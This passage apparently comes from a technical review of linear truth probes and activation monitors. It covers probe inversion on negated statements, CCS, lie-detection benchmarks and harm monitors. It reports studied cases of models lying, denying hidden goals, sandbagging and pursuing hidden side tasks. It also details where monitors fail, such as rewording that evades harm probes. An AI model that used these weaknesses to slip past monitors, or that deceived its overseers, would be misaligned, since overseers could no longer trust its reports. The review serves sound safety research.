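Here, t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, and s is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The vector m is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, so it includes the plain difference between sentences with and without "not". Both truth directions are signed features, with true and false at opposite ends.

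| Statement | t | p | t × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The product t × p is +1 whenever the sentence mentions France and −1 whenever it mentions Australia. Its sign indicates whether the claim would be true without the "not", which is very close to the association that Marks and Tegmark meant. So the polarity-sensitive direction may represent the truth of the claim before the model applies the negation.

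### Why the probe inverts

We can now work out what happens to a probe trained on affirmative statements. With p = 1, the activations are m + t(g + s), so the average for true statements minus the average for false ones is 2(g + s). The factor of 2 changes only the scale, so we can take the mass-mean probe to be w = g + s. After subtracting m, its scores are

affirmative: t (g + s) · (g + s) = t |g + s|²

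negated: t (g + s) · (g − s) = t (|g|² − |s|²)

The score for an affirmative statement always has the same sign as t, so the probe classifies affirmative statements correctly. The score for a negated statement has the same sign as t only if g is longer than s. If s is longer, true negated statements get negative scores and false ones get positive scores. If g and s are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

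Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Since t and t × p are always +1 or −1, each term contributes variance equal to its squared length, so we can put the measurements into the formula.

| Layer | \|g\|² | \|s\|² | \|g\|² − \|s\|² | Prediction for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.28 | Inverted |
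| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | about 0 | Near chance |
| 16 | larger | smaller | positive | Correct |

Probes trained on affirmative city statements separated held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, improved in the middle layers, and worked well by layer 25.

The sign of the difference determines whether a probe inverts, and the amount of noise determines how completely. At layer 7, w has a length of √0.48, or 0.69. Along that direction, affirmative statements are centred at 0.69 if true and −0.69 if false, and negated statements at −0.40 if true and 0.40 if false. If individual statements scatter around these centres with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the AUROC is almost 1 for affirmative statements and about 0.002 for negated ones. An AUROC that close to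 0 means the probe separates true from false negated statements almost as well, but ranks the false ones higher.

### What a balanced training set changes

If half of the training statements are negated, the polarity-sensitive terms cancel and the mass-mean probe is simply g. More generally, if a share q of the statements is affirmative, and true and false statements are equally common in both groups, the probe is

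w = g + (2q − 1) s

When g and s are at right angles, this probe gives negated statements the right sign as long as (2q − 1)|s|² is less than |g|². At layer 7, 2q − 1 must be below 0.10 / 0.38, or 0.26, so at least 37% of the training statements must be negated. A few negated examples are not enough at a layer where the polarity-sensitive direction dominates. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes aren't linear, so this threshold doesn't apply to them exactly, but their 3% was probably far too little.

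Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, shows the benefit of using both polarities in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which is the average of the affirmative and negated truth directions, raised the AUROC on negated statements to 0.954. Vicidomini chose layer 14 using only affirmative data, which can't show whether a layer also suits negated statements.

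Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector around the general direction. In their conference slides, they report 93.8% accuracy on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model lies, but a version of their abstract on the conference website lists 82% for realistic lies and 95% for simple ones. These results were strong in 2024, but the models, such as LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B, are small and old.

Truth probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to negation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) placed true and false statements in short written conversations. Linear probes worked fairly well when the falsehood came at the end but poorly when more conversation followed it, and Bürger and colleagues' detector had the same problem. Ending each conversation with a request to consider whether it contained lies made the linear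 probes much more accurate. The activation at the final token evidently reflects what the model is processing there, which may not be the truth of an earlier claim.

### What the model of two directions leaves out

People often describe the two truth directions, g and s, as orthogonal. A mass-mean probe can invert whether or not they are, because the cross terms g · s cancel in (g + s) · (g − s). Orthogonality matters when we treat measured variances as squared lengths, because if the directions overlapped, the variance measured along one would include part of the other's.

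The right angle also has a concrete meaning. It holds exactly when g + s and g − s are equally long, so that truth separates affirmative statements as widely as it separates negated ones. In that case the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

(|g|² − |s|²) / (|g|² + |s|²)

Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the assumption holds for that model, |s|² is about 2.4 times |g|², which is consistent with the inversion. For layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula gives −0.58.

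The other assumptions are less secure. The two directions together explain only 48% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about 66% at layer 12, so a trained probe can use information that the formula ignores. Logistic regression also finds a somewhat different direction from the difference between averages. Finally, the values +1 and −1 imply that "true" and "false" are exact opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for the two in 16 models and found that, on average, their directions were not exact opposites. The kind of probe that generalised better gave directions that were less opposed.

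The average that the derivation subtracts, m, creates a practical problem. Researchers can calculate separate averages for affirmative and negated statements, but a monitor that receives a single new sentence needs a way to choose between them. Suppose a probe gives affirmative statements scores of 1 when true and −1 when false, but gives negated statements scores of 4 when true and 2 when false. A monitor that treats every score above 0 as "true" would accept every negated statement. The AUROC within each group would still be perfect, so measuring it on negated statements alone wouldn't reveal the error.

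### The dependence on depth

Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12, which they chose because true and false statements separated well there relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions are about equally strong at that layer, while the polarity-sensitive direction dominates earlier layers and the general direction later ones. They therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

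This timing matches the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues, described earlier, which both found that the effect of "not" on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the same family, depends heavily on layers 13 and 14. Plausibly, early layers register that Paris goes with France, middle layers combine this with the "not", and later layers represent whether the whole sentence is true. But nobody has shown that the attention heads that handle negation in question answering also turn one truth direction into the other.

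Depth doesn't explain every inversion, and a probe on a late layer may still fail on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored below chance in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, where the account above would predict the best results. LLaMA 30B is an older model, and the probes used activations from the last word instead of the full stop, so those activations may have reflected the word and its association with the subject.

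### More capable models

Bao and colleagues dispute that the probes are to blame. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Layer (base, instruction-trained) | Successful topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, both versions | 12, 13 | 0 of 6 |
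| Llama 2 13B, both versions | 13, 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both versions | 12, 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-trained | 33 | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and the choice of probe made little difference among them. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models themselves, and that a simple linear probe is good enough when a model represents truth consistently.

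The results support the first half of that conclusion only for the one layer tested in each model, about a third to two-fifths of the way through. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two truth directions equally strong. When the directions are nearly equal in strength, small differences between topics can push the AUROC above or below 0.5, which could explain why the probes succeeded on four topics and failed on two. Probes trained three layers later in the same model might have succeeded on all six.

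Llama 2 7B might likewise represent truth consistently at a later layer, or it might never do so. Bao and colleagues' method for choosing the layer gave a clear peak in this model only for Spanish translations, and true and false statements on the other topics were barely separated. The 70-billion-parameter models may have passed because they represent truth differently or because they finish processing the negation earlier relative to their depth. Probing every layer of each model would distinguish these explanations.

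The pass mark is also low. An AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success, but a monitor that accurate would be almost useless.

### Learning truth without labels

Another limitation of labelled training data is that people can label only statements whose truth they know, but a truth probe would be most useful for the statements they can't label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses logical consistency instead of labels. It takes pairs of contradictory statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe that gives opposite verdicts on the two statements.

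Let a be the probe's output for the affirmative statement and n its output for the negated one, each between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is

loss = (1 − a − n)² + min(a, n)²

The first term, the consistency loss, requires the two outputs to add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

| a | n | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
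| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite verdicts but have the same loss. This holds for each pair separately, so 10 pairs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of confident verdicts with zero loss, and only one combination is correct for every pair. A probe can't produce all of these, because its verdicts have to depend on some feature of the activations. But any feature that flips between the two members of every pair allows zero loss, and the simplest is the presence of "not". A probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one has zero loss without using any information about truth.

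Burns and colleagues anticipated this. They normalised the affirmative and negated activations separately, subtracting each group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, to hide which group an activation came from. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with LLaMA 30B, but it didn't work.

| Layer | Loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
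| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. At layer 52, they had learned some other feature that gave a low loss but had no useful connection to truth. The loss doesn't determine which of a probe's two outputs means "true", so the researchers could choose whichever assignment scored higher, which made 50% the lowest possible score.

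The probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so they could separate affirmative statements from negated ones by using differences in how the two groups are spread out. A linear probe can't put nearly all the affirmative statements on one side and nearly all the negated ones on the other once each group has an average of zero, because any weighted sum of the activations then also averages zero in both groups. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57% across the variations that Levinstein and Herrmann tried. In the original CCS experiments it often exceeded 80%, but it was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model tested that works like today's chatbots.

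Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection applies to any kind of probe. A feature such as "true and commonly believed" also satisfies the loss, as long as the probe classifies a statement and its negation in opposite ways. Adding more rules of logic or probability would rule out some alternatives, but they argue that such rules can never isolate truth.

CCS has one advantage over a probe trained on affirmative statements. The two statements in a pair have opposite truth values and opposite polarities, so t changes sign within the pair but t × p doesn't. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same value on the polarity-sensitive direction. A probe that followed this direction would have a high loss because it would give both statements similar outputs, as in the row with 0.9 and 0.9. Training on pairs therefore protects CCS against the inversion derived above,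 although it also creates the risk that the probe detects "not" instead of truth.

Other pairs have the reverse effect. Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs whose members differ in a content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The direction in which the members of a pair differed most, found without labels, had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.157 with the general one. Both t and t × p change sign within these pairs, so a search for the largest difference finds the stronger direction, which in this layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B was the polarity-sensitive one.

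### Polarity-Aware CCS

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) use CCS to test whether a model treats a harmful claim and its safe counterpart as opposites. Some of their pairs are direct negations, such as a claim that some group is inferior and a claim that it is not. Others are separately worded claims on the same topic. They make two versions of each claim, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", and train a CCS probe on them. This gives four outputs per pair, here called safe-yes, safe-no, harm-yes and harm-no.

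Their first metric, polar consistency, compares outputs that should be equal. Accepting the safe claim should go with rejecting the harmful one.

Δ₁ = safe-yes − harm-yes

Δ₂ = harm-no − safe-no

polar consistency = ½ [(safe-yes − harm-no)² + (safe-no − harm-yes)²] × sign(Δ₁) × sign(Δ₂)

The second metric, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both:

contradiction index = safe-yes × harm-yes + safe-no × harm-no

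The first two rows below use outputs from the paper's own examples, and the last two are invented.

| Case | safe-yes | safe-no | harm-yes | harm-no | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe claim | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both claims | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| No preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
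| Preference depends on "Yes" or "No" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.36 | 0.42 |

Polar consistency is close to zero both when a probe separates the claims well and when it has no preference, and it is large and positive when the probe accepts both. Despite the metric's name, a higher value therefore doesn't indicate a better model. The value can be negative only when the outputs for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to 1, because otherwise Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equal. Neither metric distinguishes a model that accepts the safe claim from one that accepts the harmful claim, so readers also need to know how accurately the probe separates the two.

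Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models. Larger models separated the claims more accurately, and instruction-trained models behaved more stably when the polarity changed. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the negation but keeps an extra token in the sentence. The metrics got worse for models that had represented the contrast well and stayed about the same for the others.

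The control shows that the good results depended on the word "not" specifically, rather than on having an extra token. It doesn't show that the models had applied the negation to the claim, because a probe that only detected the word "not" would also do worse when the word was absent. The pairs also mix truth with harmfulness. A probe could separate "inferior" from "not inferior" because the model represents one claim as false, as offensive, or as something a chatbot should reject. Only the first of these concerns what the model represents as true.

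### The model, the layer or the training set

When a truth probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true, the model still encodes the difference between them. To find out why the probe reverses the labels, researchers need to train a probe on both affirmative and negated statements at the same layer and repeat the original test at other layers.

If a probe trained on both polarities works at the same layer, the training set caused the inversion, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If a probe trained only on affirmative statements works at other layers, the choice of layer also contributed, as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that model, the polarity-sensitive direction is strong at layer 7, but this leads to an inversion only if a developer trains a probe there on statements of only one polarity.

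Inversion holds for a whole model only if the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements oppose each other at every layer where truth is readable. None of these experiments establishes this for any model. Llama 2 7B is the best candidate, but Bao and colleagues tested only one layer of each version. Even if inversion held at all those layers, the model would still encode the truth of negated statements, and a probe with access to both the truth directions and the polarity could recover it. The stronger claim that a model doesn't represent the truth of negated statements at all would require balanced probes to score near 0.5 at every layer.

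A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them. A probe that flips the sign for negated statements could be accurate in the same way. Marks and Tegmark found that changing activations along their truth directions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is some evidence that the models use this information. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' outputs.

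Balancing a training set for "not" does not control for other contrasts. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements and "Answer:" after them, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one for the statements alone, and the original probes did much worse at some layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. Training on all the types of truth in the study still produced a direction that worked across them. As with negation, a probe's failure on a new kind of statement may come from gaps in its training data.

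## Detecting deception and harm from activations

Monitoring a model with a probe is harder than classifying a test set with one. The probe has to score text while the model reads or writes it, and its alarms must be accurate enough for people to keep acting on them. It also has to judge some replies, such as "I do not know", whose truth depends on which model gives them.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

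A model computes activations for every token anyway, so a linear probe costs almost nothing to add. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. A monitor of this kind works as follows:

1. The model processes the text, and the monitor takes the activations at one layer.
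2. The probe turns each token's activation into a score.
3. The monitor combines the token scores into one number, such as their average or maximum.
4. If that number is above a threshold, the system blocks the request, sends it to a slower check or alerts a person.

In one design by Kramár and colleagues, a second language model checks only the requests whose scores are neither clearly high nor clearly low. It checked fewer than 10% of requests, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the second model did alone.

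Developers choose the threshold using labelled examples. They can cap the share of harmless examples that trigger an alarm, set a minimum share of harmful examples that must trigger one, or minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and missed detections. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted sum that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

False alarms matter so much because most traffic is harmless. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies is a lie, and a monitor flags 90% of lies and 1% of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 90 lies and 999 honest replies, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds and ignores how common lies are.

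### False statements and lies

A truth probe is meant to detect false statements, but a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly. Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set by Kretschmar and colleagues, therefore treats a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

| Reply about Australia's capital | Model normally says Canberra | Model normally says Sydney |
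|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra" | Honest and true | A lie that happens to be true |
| "It is Sydney" | A lie | An honest mistake |

Some lies can be recognised from the transcript, as when an agent says every test passed after a tool reported a failure. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call these contextual falsehoods. They call the others introspective, because recognising them requires knowing something about the model that the transcript doesn't show.

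### When the lie is "I do not know"

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. Its hardest part is the harm-pressure knowledge report (HP-KR), in which a model must say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model lies if it denies knowing an answer it has given elsewhere. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect these lies.

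*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) investigates why probes also struggle with HP-KR, mainly in the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The benchmark's own probe was trained on statements the model produced when instructed to be honest or to deceive. At layer 20, its AUROC on HP-KR was 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

The wording of the replies may explain much of this result:

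| Llama's replies in HP-KR | Lies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny knowing the answer | 125 | 135 |
| Other replies | 14 | 1,865 |

A detector that flagged every denial and nothing else would catch 125 of 139 lies (89.9%) and pass 1,865 of 2,000 honest replies (93.3%). Its AUROC would be 0.916, the average of these two rates, because it gives only two possible scores. Al Zami and colleagues report the same figure for wording alone. A detector that treated denials as honest and all other replies as lies would have an AUROC of 0.084, so a probe could get 0.12 just by giving denials low scores.

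A probe trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936. The inversion therefore depends on depth, as it does for truth probes trained only on affirmative statements. That similarity doesn't establish a common cause, because the lies in HP-KR differ from most honest replies in polarity and wording as well as honesty.

Even the layer 40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. Most of the lies scored higher than the honest replies in HP-KR, but the benchmark sets its threshold on different text, allowing alarms on 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

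### Identical replies

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. A detector that used only the words of the reply would score 0.5 on them.

A score above 0.5 doesn't by itself show that a detector recognises lies. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a direction could separate them by topic. The researchers therefore scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies. The middle 95% of those scores extended up to 0.733, so a useful direction should score above that.

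They first tested persona directions. To build one, a researcher has the model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest roles, such as a whistleblower, then subtracts the average activation of the honest roles from that of the deceptive ones. A published version with 15 roles scored 0.593 on all of HP-KR at layer 40. Adding ten roles, including four that deny knowing things they do know, raised the score to 0.912.

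But on the identical replies, the two directions scored only 0.715 and 0.721, within the range of random directions. A direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies in HP-KR, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer, so it was detecting denials. On Mistral, one of the other models, the published direction scored above the random range, so persona directions don't always depend on wording alone.

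Next, the researchers built a knowledge direction. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they wrote the same denials into the model's reply. They then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. Because the denials were the same for both sets, the resulting direction can't depend on differences in the reply. The table shows its scores on replies with matched wording.

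| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly beat the random range on two models and narrowly on a third. Gemma's result is uncertain because the test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of each reply.

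These scores don't prove that the direction tracks what a model knows. The lies and honest denials are still answers to different questions, and on Llama an ordinary probe at the same layer did about as well (0.779). On all of HP-KR, the knowledge direction scored 0.865 on Llama, but only 0.349 after the researchers removed the part of it that responds to denials. On models fine-tuned to hide that they know the user's gender, the direction scored above the random range for Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but not for Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

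None of the detectors caught most of the lies at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1% of the honest replies in each Llama dataset, the best persona direction caught 47% of the lies on average and the knowledge direction caught 21%.

### A follow-up question with two answers

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data, larger probes and a follow-up question. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of them contain a falsehood. About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No".

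| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | False |
| Deceptive | False | Honest |

In this design, "No" is false as often as it is honest. A probe can't learn the label from the reply alone or from the earlier answer alone, so it has to combine them. But in HP-KR, a denial is far more likely to be a lie than any other reply is.

When they use a probe as a monitor, the researchers add a follow-up question to the conversation, write in each answer in turn and compare the two scores. A simple model shows why this helps:

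score after "Yes" = c + w + h

score after "No" = c − w − h

difference = 2w + 2h

Here, c is the effect of everything else about the conversation, such as its topic and style, and w is the probe's fixed bias towards "Yes" over "No". The term h is positive if "Yes" would be false and negative if "Yes" would be true. Subtraction removes c, and the threshold can allow for w because it is the same for every conversation. This model is idealised, because a conversation could also change how the probe responds to "Yes" and "No".

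The researchers tested the probes on agents that had a hidden side task alongside their assigned one. In one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe on a large Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. But the researchers set each threshold using the test data. They also asked a more specific question in the environments with long tasks, where a more general one caused false alarms. Both choices may make the results look better than they would be in deployment.

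In three further tests, a monitor couldn't identify the lies from the transcript alone.

**Hidden goals.** The researchers used eight models, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and an honest answer from another. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths.

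One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. For these users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the system prompt identified a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial. The probe was therefore responding to more than the words of the denial or the topic of the question.

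**Following a hint.** The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then pressured it with a hint towards another answer. In most of the larger models, probes that read across many tokens and layers separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones almost perfectly. The answers counted as lies were the ones that had switched to follow the hint, so a probe might partly have detected agreement with the hint.

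**Political censorship.** Six models answered 90 questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. On all but the smallest model, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. Comparing true and false answers to the same questions controls for topic, but the answers still differed in wording.

Asking the model directly detected hidden goals about as well as probing its activations. Comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the follow-up question gave a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the researchers' main probe. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the question, which prompts the model to compute whether it has told the truth.

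A follow-up question isn't enough by itself, though. One probe in Liars' Bench reads the activation at "No" after "Was your last response deceptive?" and scored only 0.14 on HP-KR with Llama. It doesn't compare "Yes" with "No", and it differs from the FIBS probes in training data, layers and model, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

### A high AUROC with few lies caught

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can rank examples well and still miss many lies at a strict threshold. The researchers gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning an online purchase, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. They then checked each agent's reports against a record of its actions. A probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others.

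| False alarms per harmless turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The columns use different units. A run averaged 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn would affect 28% of honest runs if the alarms were independent. The AUROC suggests that the true share is much lower. At this threshold, 43.2% of deceptive runs score too low to trigger an alarm, so they rank below every honest run that triggers one. If a share f of honest runs trigger an alarm, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.432f. The AUROC is 0.979, so f is at most about 5%, assuming the AUROC compares whole runs.

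The detection rates are imprecise because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The 56.8% rate means 21 runs were detected, and two more detections would have raised it to 62%.

The probe also used activations from a different model than the one that made the false claims. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Google's Gemini into GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM. GLM's activations can reflect a mismatch between a report and the tool results in the transcript, but they can't show what Gemini believed, so the result is evidence only about contextual falsehoods.

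### Polarity, topic, style, length or type of lie

When a lie detector fails on new data, polarity is only one possible cause, because new data usually differ in several ways.

The most obvious difference between a probe's training and test data is often the type of lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on Liars' Bench examples in which a model was told to deceive. With the most data and full access to the model, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.99 on that type of lie and 0.67 on others. Llama's probe scored 0.49 on lies in which the model chose a wrong answer to a hazardous question. Training on more examples usually made the probes slightly worse on new types, which suggests they were learning details of the training set. But the types also differ in topic, wording and polarity, so the lower scores aren't necessarily due to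 the type of lie.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told because the scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Training on instructed lies is easier, but it may leave a monitor weaker on the spontaneous lies that matter in deployment.

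Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that conversation length can make lie detection fail even when the lie stays the same. Their remedy was to end each conversation with a request to look for lies. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less, so the remedy worked partly by giving every conversation the same ending.

The table shows which explanations each experiment can separate.

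| Experiment | What it varies | What it controls | What remains mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Zami and colleagues, identical replies | Whether a denial is true | Polarity and wording of the reply | Topic of the question |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | Whether a denial is true | Polarity, and the goal in question | Differences between fine-tuned models |
| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Text after the lie | The lie itself | Length and the content of the added text |
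| Goyal and colleagues | Type of lie | The model and the probe | Topic, wording and polarity |

None of these experiments changes polarity alone. The tests of truth probes came closer, since they inserted "not" and changed little else, but they used factual statements instead of lies. It is therefore still largely unknown whether a lie detector misreads polarity. The HP-KR evidence shows only that some detectors respond to the wording of a denial, which includes its polarity.

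### Harm monitors and warnings

Harm monitors have a similar problem with text that mentions a danger in order to prevent it. A monitor that detects only the topic would flag both a request to write a malicious attachment and the warning "Never open attachments like this one."

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this using pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it. Schwarz trained probes on general collections of harmful and harmless requests and set the threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs and the false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

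| Model | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | XSTest prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

The two kinds of harmless text gave opposite results. XSTest's prompts use alarming words but are about safe topics, while Schwarz's legitimate requests are about dangerous ones. A probe that detects dangerous topics correctly leaves XSTest's prompts unflagged but wrongly flags Schwarz's requests.

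The harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the scores reflect more than topic. However, the legitimate request in one pair often scored higher than the harmful request in another, so no single threshold can separate the two kinds of request. Probes trained on the matched pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on pairs they hadn't seen. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.95 after the same training, so the requests could still be told apart largely by their wording.

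Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes also depend on how a request is phrased. They replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. Rewording the edited requests in a different style raised the figure to between 83% and 100% in the cases they tested.

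Their probes also gave false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with at most 1.2% for Schwarz's. The two studies used different layers, kinds of probe and thresholds, so a false-alarm rate describes only the monitor tested.

Neither study tested negation directly. Schwarz's pairs differ in the action requested, while a warning can differ from a harmful request by as little as "do not". Failures on Schwarz's pairs make failures on negated pairs plausible, but the failure rate could be higher or lower.

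Some probes should score a prompt differently depending on whether a warning comes before or after the harmful text. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs, MultiMax, combines the highest token scores, so a long harmless text doesn't dilute a short attack as it would in an average. But each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later words can't change the scores of earlier ones, and a maximum can't fall as the text gets longer. If someone pastes in a malicious script and then asks how to block it, the question can't lower the score the script has already produced, though it could if it came first.

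Training the probe to give such scripts lower scores in general can reduce this problem, but might also make it miss attacks. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on "hard negatives", harmless texts that are difficult to distinguish from attacks. Warnings may make up only a small part of that category, so a probe could do well on the category overall and still do poorly on warnings.

Published false-alarm rates for deployed probes on warnings and denials are hard to find. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) counts warnings and refusals as safe and gives an example in which its monitor correctly leaves a refusal unflagged, but one example can't establish a false-alarm rate. *SITO* (2026) found that a commercial filter flagged only 1.3% of deliberately difficult harmless texts in English, but the filter classifies text without using a model's activations.

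### Testing a monitor for polarity

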